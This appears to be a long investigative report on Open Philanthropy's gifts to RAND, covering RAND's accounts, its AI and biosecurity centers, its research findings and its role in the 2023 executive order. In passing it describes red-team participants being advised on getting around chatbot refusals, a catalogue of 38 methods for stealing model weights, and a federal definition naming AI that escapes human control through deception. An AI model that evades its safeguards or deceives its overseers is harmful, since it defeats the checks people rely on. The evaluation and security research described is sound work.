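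In its 2024 accounts, RAND recorded $3.8 million of that year's contributions as free of donor restrictions and $28.9 million as restricted. It therefore cannot have recorded most of Open Philanthropy's $24 million as unrestricted contributions that year. RAND may have counted some of the money in another year or on another line. It may also have classed the gifts as restricted, because accountants apply that label to money promised for later years even when the donor has set no purpose. A "discretionary" gift can therefore appear in the accounts as "restricted", and that label alone does not show that Open Philanthropy controlled the research.

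RAND has since corrected the 2024 figures. Its managers found that it had treated some contributions as restricted to a purpose when they were not, kept other funds classified as restricted after their time limit had passed, and counted some conditional revenue too early. The correction moved $9.3 million in net assets from restricted to unrestricted. It also lowered total revenue for 2024 by $3.4 million but did not affect the contributions line, so the percentages in the table hardly change.

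Other published figures use different definitions. The lower fiscal 2025 revenue on RAND's funding page excludes subcontracts and research that RAND initiated, and the page lists contributions of $59.2 million. The year's awards are about 3 percent of that revenue and 21 percent of those contributions. The tax return for fiscal 2024 differs even more. Data extracted from it by the news organization ProPublica show contributions of $430 million, or 93.2 percent of RAND's revenue. The tax form counts government grants as contributions, so this figure would make Open Philanthropy's $24 million look like a minor part of RAND's charitable income.

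### Who else gave in 2025?

Contributions to RAND nearly tripled between fiscal 2024 and 2025, while revenue from contracts and grants stayed at about $426 million. Open Philanthropy's announced awards fell by almost half over the same period, so other donors probably supplied most of the increase, unless Open Philanthropy made large awards it did not announce.

Most of the donors are hard to identify. RAND (2026) has published its tax return for fiscal 2025, but US law lets a charity like RAND omit donors' names from the public copy. RAND's funder list is more useful. It names seven sources of unrestricted gifts, including the Stone Effective Giving Fund and Longview, apparently the organization that advises wealthy donors on catastrophic risks. Donors who gave for a specific purpose include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded AI safety research, and Effektiv Spenden,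 a German charity that raises money for causes popular with effective altruists. The same list includes the insurers State Farm and Liberty Mutual, and Joyce and Donald Rumsfeld.

So Open Philanthropy was not RAND's only donor with an interest in catastrophic risk. That makes RAND less dependent on a single funder, though perhaps no less dependent on funders who share one outlook. The donors' names do not show how much each gave or what the directed gifts were for. Some of the named donors are intermediaries. The National Philanthropic Trust has one entry for Coefficient Giving and another, among the directed gifts, with no adviser named. The second entry could be the Canary grant or a gift from someone else. Vanguard Charitable, Fidelity Charitable and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation also pass on money for donors whom RAND does not name.

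At the end of September 2025, a single donor, whom RAND does not identify, accounted for about 68 percent of the contributions RAND was still waiting to receive, or roughly $35 million. That is nearly three times what Open Philanthropy is known to have awarded RAND for AI that year, so either another donor made a very large promise or the public record of Open Philanthropy's giving is incomplete. The Audacious Project's support for Canary might explain part of the sum, but the project pools money from many donors, who may have signed separate agreements.

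RAND also groups its restricted funds by purpose, and donors were giving more for two of them. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the balance for general support, which RAND can largely spend as it chooses, rose from $18.4 million to $42.2 million. The balance for "Global and Emerging Risks", the kind of risk that interests Open Philanthropy, rose from $8.6 million to $18.6 million.

### How a small share can pay for most of a program

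Federal agencies supplied 92 percent of RAND's US revenue from contracts and grants in fiscal 2025, up from 89 percent the year before. The federal share of RAND's total income is lower, because that also includes gifts, investment returns and work for foreign clients. On either measure, the US government pays for far more of RAND's work than any donor does. Defenders of Open Philanthropy's gifts can fairly point out that 2 to 5 percent of revenue is unlikely to make RAND as a whole dependent on the funder.

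But Matheny cannot move contract money to a subject he thinks is more important. RAND's leaders can direct only a much smaller pool of money. In fiscal 2024, RAND drew about $8.4 million from investments that its board had set aside for its own purposes. The Open Philanthropy gifts dated in that year totaled almost three times that amount.

A new program depends especially on this pool because it has no clients yet. The $6 million gift for TASP equals about 1 percent of RAND's revenue in fiscal 2024, but it would cover 60 percent of a center's annual budget if that budget were $10 million. RAND's accounts do not give TASP's actual budget, so they do not show how much of the center's work Open Philanthropy paid for.

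## What did the money build inside RAND, and what has it found?

RAND runs most of its donor-funded AI work in a division called Global and Emerging Risks, which also covers biotechnology, climate change and rivalry between major powers. The division began with two centers. TASP studied technology competition and risk, and the Meselson Center studied biological threats and emerging technologies. RAND CAST now continues the work of both.

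The division's two most recent heads came from national security jobs. Jim Mitre, who led it before 2026, had spent more than a decade in senior posts at the Defense Department and was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy. In January 2026 he became RAND's chief research officer, responsible for research priorities and for standards of quality and independence across its US work (RAND, 2026). His deputy, Matan Chorev, took over the division on March 12 (RAND, 2026). Chorev had joined RAND a year earlier and had previously helped run the State Department's policy planning staff. Mitre, who led a division with many private donors, now helps decide what the rest of RAND studies.

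### From TASP to RAND CAST

Jeff Alstott was TASP's founding director. SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a speaker profile from a Singapore conference on AI, lists earlier posts at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, two White House offices where Matheny had also worked. In April 2025 Alstott was also running a technology forecasting program at the National Science Foundation, so he had a federal role while directing a donor-funded center.

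Alstott still had the title of TASP's founding director that month. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (2026) records that by January 14, 2026, RAND CAST was hosting a workshop in Washington with an outside organization called Helena. RAND probably formed the new center between those dates. TASP's work on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) seems to have gone to a separate center. A TASP job advertisement described a team on that subject, and the division now has a center on it under Joel Predd.

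RAND's *Staff* names Sella Nevo as CAST's founding director, with separate heads for AI policy, AI security, biological risk, and the overlap of AI and biology. The center also works on AI's demand for electricity and is building "AI analysts" to speed up its own research. It has published no headcount. In an advertisement for a head of AI security, RAND described two teams with a total of at least 15 researchers, and a CAST biology report from June 2026 has 15 authors, so the whole center probably employs several dozen people. The AI security post is a renewable three-year appointment, which is sensible when donors have not promised money for longer.

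The China Research Center is a separate part of the division. Its director, Jude Blanchette, holds a chair for the study of China's internal politics, its social and economic problems, and its nonmilitary competition with the United States (RAND's *International Chairs*). The chair is named after a donor called Tang, and the division's supporters include a Michael Tang, so Open Philanthropy was probably not the center's only funder.

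The public record ties Open Philanthropy's money to these activities with varying certainty:

| Part of RAND | Evidence of Open Philanthropy's support |
|---|---|
| TASP | Matheny assigned it the whole August 2024 gift |
| Technology policy training | A stated use of four gifts |
| Graduate school | A stated use of two gifts, with no breakdown |
| China Research Center | A stated use of two gifts, with no breakdown |
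| Canary | A grant for the project itself |
| Meselson Center | A separate biosecurity gift matches its subject, but the description does not name the center |
| RAND CAST | Coefficient Giving is among the division's donors, with no amount or project given |

According to RAND, CAST starts much of its research independently, with donors' support. RAND lists 19 philanthropic supporters for the whole division, including Founders Pledge and the Pew Charitable Trusts. It lists Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures separately, although they have mostly been the same source of money. The list does not match donors to centers, so outsiders cannot tell whether CAST could survive losing any one donor.

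### Where do the fellows go?

Open Philanthropy's "technology policy training program" is almost certainly the Technology and Security Policy Fellowship, which Matheny was advertising in 2023. *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, a page on an effective altruism website, listed the fellowship's terms. People could apply at any stage from undergraduate study to mid-career. Appointments typically lasted six months and could be renewed for up to three years, and US fellows received between $40,000 and $200,000. Fellows worked on TASP's subjects with mentors from RAND.

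Applicants also had to be able to obtain and keep a government security clearance. This makes sense for a program that prepares people for government, and it lets fellows help with classified work. It also shuts out many foreign researchers, and anyone unwilling to go through a background check, before RAND has considered their ideas.

TASP claimed in a RAND job advertisement, *AI Policy Research Resident*, that it had alumni at the National Security Council, the Defense Department, Congress, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls. It also listed the US and UK AI safety institutes, the European Union's AI Office, and three leading developers (Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI). RAND gave no numbers or dates and did not distinguish fellows from former staff. The list is good evidence that people from TASP reached these places, but it would be accurate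 even if only one person had gone to each.

Open Philanthropy has not explained whether its money for RAND's graduate school paid for scholarships, teaching or something else. The school, now called the RAND School of Public Policy, has campuses in Santa Monica and Washington, and CAST takes on its students as researchers.

### Canary

RAND and METR divide Canary's work by type of danger. METR tests whether an AI system can carry out long tasks autonomously, which bears on the risk that people lose control of it. RAND mainly tests whether a system would help someone do harm, according to METR. RAND's work is therefore closer to what security institutions already know how to study.

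On the Audacious Project's website, RAND and METR say they plan to make it possible by 2027 for any new AI system to go through rigorous safety tests before its release. They intend to develop better tests, run them and share the results with policymakers. They claim to have already evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic, but don't separate RAND's work from METR's. RAND quotes Matheny as calling Canary the first project to apply RAND's methods to frontier systems "while still in development". Such testing requires developers to give evaluators access before a release.

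### How hard is it to steal a trained model?

RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Alstott and four co-authors, to give companies and officials a common way to describe how well a developer protects a model's weights from theft. RAND announced the report on May 30 in the newsletter *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024).

Nevo's team interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and four more were independent experts who had worked at such companies. The others were six government security specialists, six security experts from industry, and two specialists in insider threats. The team used these interviews and published sources to list 38 attack methods in nine categories, from stolen passwords to bribery and military seizure. It usually included a method only if it had evidence that someone had used it successfully.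 It made exceptions when most of the experts who commented thought a new method was likely to work, or when several reported attacks that were not public.

The experts then helped score each method from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for five classes of attacker. They assumed the target was an average technology company with ordinary protections, unless the method was meant to defeat a particular defense. The team discussed provisional scores with the experts and held workshops where they could debate in person. Each published score is a rounded judgment of the experts' overall opinion, because some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers.

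The five security levels follow from the five classes. Each level is the protection needed against one class of attacker and all the weaker ones:

| Level | Attackers it is meant to withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal groups and hostile insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state cyber agencies |
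| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

A defense normally first appears at the lowest level where the attack it stops scores above 1. Suppose the experts scored a method 1 for amateurs, professional hackers and criminal groups, but 3 for state agencies. Protection against it would start at Level 4. Eight of the 38 methods fit this pattern and are probably out of reach for everyone except states. The team then adjusted the levels with the experts, partly so that one failed defense would not expose the weights.

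RAND concluded that developers could take most of the urgent steps within about a year. These included keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, watching for insider threats and hiring outside teams to test the defenses. In 2024 nobody could protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable states, as Level 5 requires. RAND thought the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and install, and doubted that companies would do this without outside encouragement.

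The scores are weakest for attacks by states, which matter most for national security. The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed much more about states, whose best methods are secret. They agreed that attacks specific to AI were very uncertain. Most of them commented on fewer than half of the 38 methods. Dan Lahav, a co-author of the report, now heads Irregular, a security company that can gain business when developers take theft seriously. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* presents the report as its chief executive's joint work with RAND. I don't think this makes the scheme wrong, since the report shows how it was built and reviewers from inside and outside RAND checked it, but the top two levels rest heavily on expert opinion that readers cannot test.

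A more basic objection is that some models need no such protection, because guarding a developer's own copies achieves nothing once it has released the weights to the public. Nevo's team acknowledged a lively debate over which models, if any, deserve protection. They declined to settle it and wrote the levels for whichever models someone decides to protect.

The report's funding statement credits "gifts from RAND supporters" without naming a donor. The Meselson Center produced the report, and Matheny co-authored the 2023 interim version. The acknowledgments thank Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, among the people who contributed to editing, reviewing and strategic thinking. His contribution doesn't show that Open Philanthropy paid for the report or influenced its conclusions, but he was closely tied to the most likely donor, and readers needed the donor's name to judge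 whether that mattered.

### Computing power as a policy tool

CAST's research on computing power ("compute") deals with the stage before there are any weights to steal. RAND says the program aims to measure how much compute frontier AI needs and to find ways for governments to use compute as a policy tool.

Training needs can be estimated with some simple arithmetic. For the common type of language model, the number of calculations is about

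C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, calculations. Dividing this by the speed of a chip gives a rough idea of how many chips a developer must run, and for how long.

This is useful to governments because chips are physical goods, so they can count them and restrict their export. Software and ideas are much harder to track. A government can also require companies to report any training run above a certain amount of compute, which spares smaller developers the paperwork. The 2023 executive order used such a threshold.

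Such rules do not stop a country from stealing a trained model. According to estimates in the weights report, training GPT-4 would have taken a single chip thousands of years and reportedly cost $78 million. Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $1 million would buy at least 200 billion tokens, or about 150 billion words. These 2024 prices are out of date, but they show why a country short of chips might try to steal a model it could not afford to train. Export controls therefore make the security of weights more important.

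Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less compute, so models that would once have exceeded a fixed threshold fall below it. Officials can lower the threshold or add tests of what a model can do, but a lower threshold covers more models that are harmless, and testing requires the kind of work Canary does.

RAND says donors fund much of CAST's research but does not say how much of the compute program they fund. In an August 2026 interview with RAND, Chorev said that no emerging power has the combination of chips, compute, capital, talent and energy needed to build frontier AI, and that even the United States and China will depend on others for key resources.

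### Could chatbots help plan a biological attack in 2023?

RAND's best-known experiment on AI risk tested whether the chatbots of summer 2023 would help a group without a state's resources plan a biological attack. The interim report found that AI could generate concerning text but left its practical effect for later research, according to the abstract reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*.

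In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) then measured that effect with a "red team" exercise, in which researchers play the attackers. They wrote four scenarios, each with a different attacker: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilize a region, and a private military company. Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two chatbots, labeled A and B.

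Each of these 12 teams had three members. Mouton and his co-authors suggested that every team include a strategist, someone who knew biology and someone who knew language models. Members could each work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. They could not use printed sources or the dark web, and they received advice on getting around a chatbot's refusals. The researchers assigned the teams at random so that access to a chatbot would not depend on planning skill.

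They also added three teams with chatbots to the third scenario. Two had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The third knew language models very well but had no background in biology or operations. These teams allowed a rough check on whether a chatbot helps people more when they lack a particular skill.

Four biologists and four security experts judged each written plan. They scored its biology and its operations separately, from 1 for a plan that could not work to 9 for one with no visible flaws. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan with a 9 for biology and a 1 for operations gets √(9 × 1), or 3, although its ordinary average would be 5. The formula reflects that an attack needs both parts to work.

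The plans made with chatbots were not significantly more viable than those made without them. Some participants complained that the chatbots refused requests or gave vague or inaccurate answers. The researchers found some answers troubling, but these generally repeated information already available online.

However, the experiment could have detected only a large effect, because it had just four internet-only teams. The researchers also thought that differences in skill and approach between teams probably mattered much more than access to a chatbot. A simple comparison of four teams with eight, ignoring the scenarios, reaches the usual 5 percent level of statistical significance only if the averages differ by about 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much the teams' scores vary). If the standard deviation were 1.5 points, the chatbots would have had to raise the average score by about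 two points on a nine-point scale. Having eight judges score each plan makes each team's score more reliable but does not increase the number of teams being compared.

Mouton and colleagues still concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the chatbots' abilities. That conclusion is too strong for a test this small, which could easily have missed a moderate benefit. They were more careful about the future, noting that they had not measured how far the chatbots were from being useful, and they recommended that future tests include more teams and more models. The result covers only models from 2023 and does not show whether current systems are safe.

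### What has RAND found since?

On the last day of 2025, RAND published a much more worrying assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). Brent and McKelvey concluded from conversations with three models released in 2024 that AI could already guide a motivated user toward a biological weapon. They also criticized safety assessments that count the need for "tacit knowledge", skill supposedly learned only through practice, as a barrier. They argued that a model can explain in words more of what a project requires than these assessments assume, so the assessments may give a false sense of security.

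Brent and McKelvey's paper tested something different from the 2024 experiment, so it does not refute that study's findings. Mouton's team compared plans made with and without chatbots, while Brent and McKelvey judged the models' answers and had no comparison group limited to the internet. Accurate answers are a cause for concern, and the paper's examples support the worry that the newer models may well have been more dangerous, but its method could not measure how much more someone could achieve with a model than without one. RAND published the paper in a series for expert perspectives, whereas the 2024 study was a research report.

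CAST has since produced more technical work. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a March post by a University of Virginia author, describes a CAST report on whether language models can design DNA that works when a laboratory makes it. The post's title indicates that they can, and its author wrote that the center was "on a roll lately".

In June, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven AI agents, systems that can use other software as well as answer questions, could choose and operate specialized biological software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* reports that the agents could manage the first steps, which might reduce the expertise a person needs to use such tools. The paper calls for targeted tests of whether agents can also carry out design work, and it does not claim to show that an agent could produce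 a weapon.

The funding statement in that report is clearer than the one for the weights study because it names the program that paid for the work, the Audacious Project. RAND also directs readers to a full list of CAST's donors and states that clients and donors have no influence over findings or recommendations, though this is RAND's own assurance.

*Five Things* (2026), a biodefense newsletter, praised RAND in July for including models with publicly available weights in what appears to be the same study. One of these, GLM-5.1, had performed best on the tasks. The five security levels offer little protection here, because better security at AI companies cannot prevent the misuse of a model that anyone can download.

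The following report dealt with a problem that Brent and McKelvey had raised, the quality of the tests themselves. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a statistical method familiar from school examinations. It estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test takers together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the chance that a model answers correctly is

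P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. If every current model is far above a question's difficulty, they all get it right and the answers no longer show which one is better.

Ellison and his co-authors found that many tasks had reached this point. Models still scored differently on others, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real risks. A model's overall score can therefore hide progress on those tasks. The link between those tasks and an actual attack is still a theory, and a benchmark does not test what a person could do with the model's help.

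### Did the 2024 result suit Open Philanthropy?

In 2024, RAND could detect no added danger from two of the chatbots then available, a finding that ran counter to the donor's concerns about AI and biological weapons. The authors began with the same comparison Matheny had made in 2022, between the low cost of making a dangerous virus and the high cost of developing a vaccine, so they had not started out as skeptics.

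Open Philanthropy made five more awards to RAND after the study appeared, including the grant for Canary, so the inconvenient result evidently did not end its support. RAND's catalog entry lists the study under Global and Emerging Risks and its Acquisition and Technology Policy Program, but this does not establish that Open Philanthropy paid for it.

The result was also easier for a donor worried about catastrophe to accept than it might seem, because Open Philanthropy's case for funding AI safety rests on what future systems could do. Mouton's team recommended watching those systems closely and running larger tests. A finding that no plausible AI system could help with such an attack would have been much harder to accept, because it would have weakened the case for paying RAND to continue the research.

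RAND's later biological studies fit the donor's concerns much better. AI systems improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, which would have made honest researchers more worried, so the better fit is not in itself a sign of bias. But none of the later studies described here repeats the comparison between people with AI and people with only the internet, so RAND's view changed partly because it measured something different. A larger version of the 2024 experiment, with current models, would show how much of the added risk is real.

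## What part did RAND play in the 2023 executive order on AI?

RAND staff were advising the White House on AI risk before RAND published its chatbot experiment or its full report on model weights. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Several of its provisions resemble recommendations that Jeff Alstott, the founding director of TASP, had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks earlier.

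RAND reportedly contributed mainly to section 4, on safety and security, which fills about a quarter of the 36 pages in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Most of the order dealt with other matters, such as jobs, civil rights, privacy and competition.

### What developers had to report

Biden gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start collecting information from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. The order defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many fields. They also had to be good at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to become so.

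The definition gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model could qualify even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. The third example put loss of control, long a concern of AI risk researchers, into a federal definition.

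Companies had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the finished weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself. The order did not require them to run such tests. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

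In Section 4, Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. He told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, because a buyer could use the DNA to build a dangerous virus.

### Which models were large enough?

Commerce could set and update the technical conditions for reporting. Until it set them, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

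The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, which estimates training compute from the number of weights and tokens, shows how the main threshold worked. Suppose a company trained a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about a third of the threshold, so the company would not have had to report. A model with 1 trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens would have been above it:

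6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

The rule covered a computing cluster if it was in one data center, had fast connections between its machines, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, it would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for reporting a model. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic.

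In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, his testimony to the Senate subcommittee, Alstott (2023) described 10²⁶ operations as several times more than any earlier AI system had used. If he was right, no existing model exceeded the main threshold when Biden signed the order. The reporting requirement was aimed at the next generation of models, so it mattered that companies had to report their plans.

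### The legal basis

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct and support industry for national defense. The order does not cite a specific provision, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that Biden relied mainly on section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department has mostly used this power for one-time surveys of industries that matter to defense, and it had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

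Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry groups questioned whether this was legal. Some argued that the act concerns production rather than restriction, and others that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI memorandum calls both arguments legally dubious but describes the order's use of section 705 as aggressive for peacetime. Open-ended reporting was also unusual. When Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected even to peacetime surveys as an inappropriate intrusion into American businesses.

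The legal basis also limited what anyone could put into the order. Section 705 lets the government collect information, but a full system for licensing AI models would almost certainly have needed a new law.

Biden based the cloud rules separately on an existing national emergency over malicious cyber activity, according to his message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*. Trump had already used that emergency to address foreign hackers' use of American cloud services, in an order he issued on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended.

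### How good is the evidence of RAND's role?

The best evidence that RAND contributed to the order is its own admission. In 2025 a spokesperson told Fox News, for the article *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, that RAND researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis to inform the EO" at policymakers' request. RAND had little reason to invent this, since Trump had revoked the order by then and RAND still wanted to work with his administration.

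The claim that RAND wrote text for the order comes from a Politico report of December 15, 2023, which drew on a researcher's account and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. Senator Cruz summarized the report in a September 2024 letter asking Matheny for documents (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Politico reported that RAND's "senior information scientist" and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Alstott held the title of senior information scientist. Cruz is a hostile reader, but he attributes these details to Politico rather than to his own inquiry.

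Other outlets repeated Politico's story in stronger terms. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) called RAND's part "critical", and The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* wrote that RAND had "heavily shaped" the order. Both relied on Politico, so neither adds independent evidence.

The accounts differ on what RAND supplied. According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson quoted in Politico's report described its work as initial recommendations for some provisions, which Cruz thought played down RAND's role. By 2025, RAND was describing its contribution as expertise and analysis. These descriptions may all refer to the same documents, because a recommendation can include suggested wording. The drafts would settle the question, but neither Cruz nor RAND's spokespeople quote them.

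RAND and Cruz also seem to disagree about Matheny's role. RAND told Fox News that he had "no role" in crafting the order. Cruz wrote to Matheny that, days before Biden signed it, "You openly admitted that RAND assisted the White House" in drafting it. Both statements can be true, since Matheny could have been describing work that others at RAND did. But if Cruz meant the remarks on Politico's recording, "openly" is misleading, because Matheny made them at an internal meeting.

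Even if RAND's denial is accurate, it covers only the writing of the order. Alstott told the senators that his testimony built on earlier testimony by Matheny, who also decided how to use Open Philanthropy's gifts. Matheny could have greatly influenced RAND's advice without seeing a draft of the order.

### Comparing Alstott, Muehlhauser and the order

Alstott testified on September 19, 2023. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023) lists two other witnesses, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Dewey Murdick, Matheny's successor at CSET. Two of the three witnesses came from institutions that had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. Alstott made six recommendations and said his opinions were his own, not RAND's.

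Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended most of the early AI gifts to RAND, had published a longer list, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), on April 17, the same month as the first gift. He wrote that the list reflected his opinions rather than Open Philanthropy's, and that any of the ideas might prove harmful. He also wrote that none of them was original to him and that experts had begun to draft details for most.

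The table follows Alstott's six recommendations.

| Subject | Alstott, September 2023 | Muehlhauser, April 2023 | Section 4 of the order, October 2023 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing clusters | Report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and check who trains large models on them | Track advanced chips and license large clusters | Owners report large clusters; planned cloud rules cover foreign customers | Partial match; cloud record-keeping began with the 2021 order |
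| Theft of models | Require good security, perhaps above 10²⁶ operations | Require very strict security | Developers report their security measures above 10²⁶ operations | Same number, weaker duty |
| Safety tests | Require independent assessments; unsafe models could be held back | Require tests, some by an independent auditor | Developers report the results of tests | Same subject, much weaker duty |
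| Sharing safety problems | Create a safe harbor for companies and government | Create a narrow antitrust safe harbor; require some incident reports | No safe harbor; an advisory board covers security and incident response | No match |
| Buyers of synthetic DNA | Require sellers of DNA and DNA-making machines to check customers | Not on the list | A framework encourages customer screening; federal research funders make its use a condition | Partial match; draws on existing government guidance |
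| Dangerous DNA sequences | Require screening above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Not on the list | The same framework covers sequences, with no set length | Partial match; draws on existing government guidance |

Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. This is roughly true of their subjects, five of which section 4 covers, but not of the measures he proposed. Section 4 contains no safe harbor, which would protect companies from legal trouble when they share safety problems with each other or the government. On model security and testing, the order made companies describe what they had done rather than meet requirements, as Alstott wanted. He compared independent assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, but nothing in section 4 let an official stop a release.

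The shared figure of 10²⁶ operations is the closest match. Alstott and the White House probably didn't choose it separately. But Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, when work on it may have been well under way, so he could have been repeating a number already in a draft. Muehlhauser had not used that figure, and instead suggested as much computing power as $1 billion could buy as an example of a threshold for export controls.

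The other numbers match less well. An advanced 2023 chip, such as Nvidia's H100, could perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision then common in training, so a cluster capable of 10²⁰ would need about 100,000 of them. That is ten times the size Alstott suggested. Neither his list nor Muehlhauser's includes the separate threshold for biological models.

Muehlhauser's list, Alstott's testimony and Section 4 of the order all cover computing clusters, model security and testing. Section 4 leaves out much of the rest of Muehlhauser's list, including export controls on AI models, security features built into chips, licenses for developers, clearer legal liability, and a way to shut down large clusters in an emergency. Muehlhauser did not mention DNA synthesis, so that part of Alstott's testimony cannot have come from his list. It fits RAND's work on biosecurity and Matheny's long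 interest in the subject.

The similarities don't show who influenced whom. Matheny (2023) testified to a Senate committee on March 8, nearly six weeks before Muehlhauser published, and Muehlhauser took his ideas from others. Ten days before the order, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded AI policy groups had appeared in Washington in recent months. Most had links to effective altruism, and some wanted limits on advanced models. Many of the people exchanging these ideas shared a funder, and they probably agreed on a good deal before they received any funding.

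### Was it assistance or an "influence operation"?

The AI researcher who criticized RAND to Politico accepted that outsiders may help officials write policy. Liberty Nation, a conservative commentary site, quotes the researcher as saying that RAND went further, acting as "the initial recommender for key provisions" instead of helping the administration carry out its own priorities. In the researcher's view, this turned RAND from a "technical assistance operation" into an "influence operation".

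This is consistent with RAND's account that officials asked and its researchers answered. Officials often consult experts because they have not yet decided what to do, so the experts who answer are the first to recommend something. Making the first recommendation is also normal for RAND, which, according to Matheny, often persuades clients to change their questions.

As safeguards, RAND has reviewers check its ordinary studies and names the funders when it publishes them. The draft sent to the White House was not a published study, so the public did not learn who had paid for it. In its comments to Fox News, RAND did not say whether the money came from donors, a federal contract or its own funds.

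Alstott's testimony, which carried a notice that it was not a research publication, shows why review matters. Alstott told the senators that existing AI models could already assist nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics. RAND later tested that summer's chatbots and found that they did not significantly improve attack plans. Both claims can be true, because a chatbot can assist someone without offering more than the internet does. But a senator who heard Alstott would have thought the danger better established than RAND's research soon suggested.

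An "influence operation" usually hides its purpose or its source, and there is little sign of that here. Alstott had made his recommendations in public, and Open Philanthropy announced its gifts on its website. The officials who asked for help knew they were asking RAND, and they probably knew Alstott too, since he had worked at the White House. The public did not know that RAND had contributed to the text until Politico reported it.

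Cruz offers a commercial motive in the Senate Commerce Committee letter. He argues that the order protected established AI companies and that RAND had ties to two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI. Matheny was one of the five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Cruz describes as overseeing the company. Muehlhauser disclosed in his list that he sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares. These ties were real, and people who have them should not be the only ones advising the government on how to regulate Anthropic.

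Little in the order supports this theory. Its thresholds required only the few companies able to pay for the largest training runs to report, and exempted their smaller competitors. A rival that grew large enough would also have had to report, but the paperwork would have cost very little compared with the training. Cruz ignored the thresholds when he claimed that the order let officials monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model". He also called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, although most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

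RAND's influence is easier to explain by shared beliefs than by profit. Open Philanthropy and Matheny both worried about catastrophe, and his staff advised officials to regulate the largest models. The donor's concerns could therefore reach the White House without anyone issuing instructions. RAND's advice went beyond technical help, because deciding what companies must disclose is a political choice. But if RAND's drafts resembled Alstott's testimony, officials removed or weakened most of what he wanted.

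### What would the order have contained without RAND?

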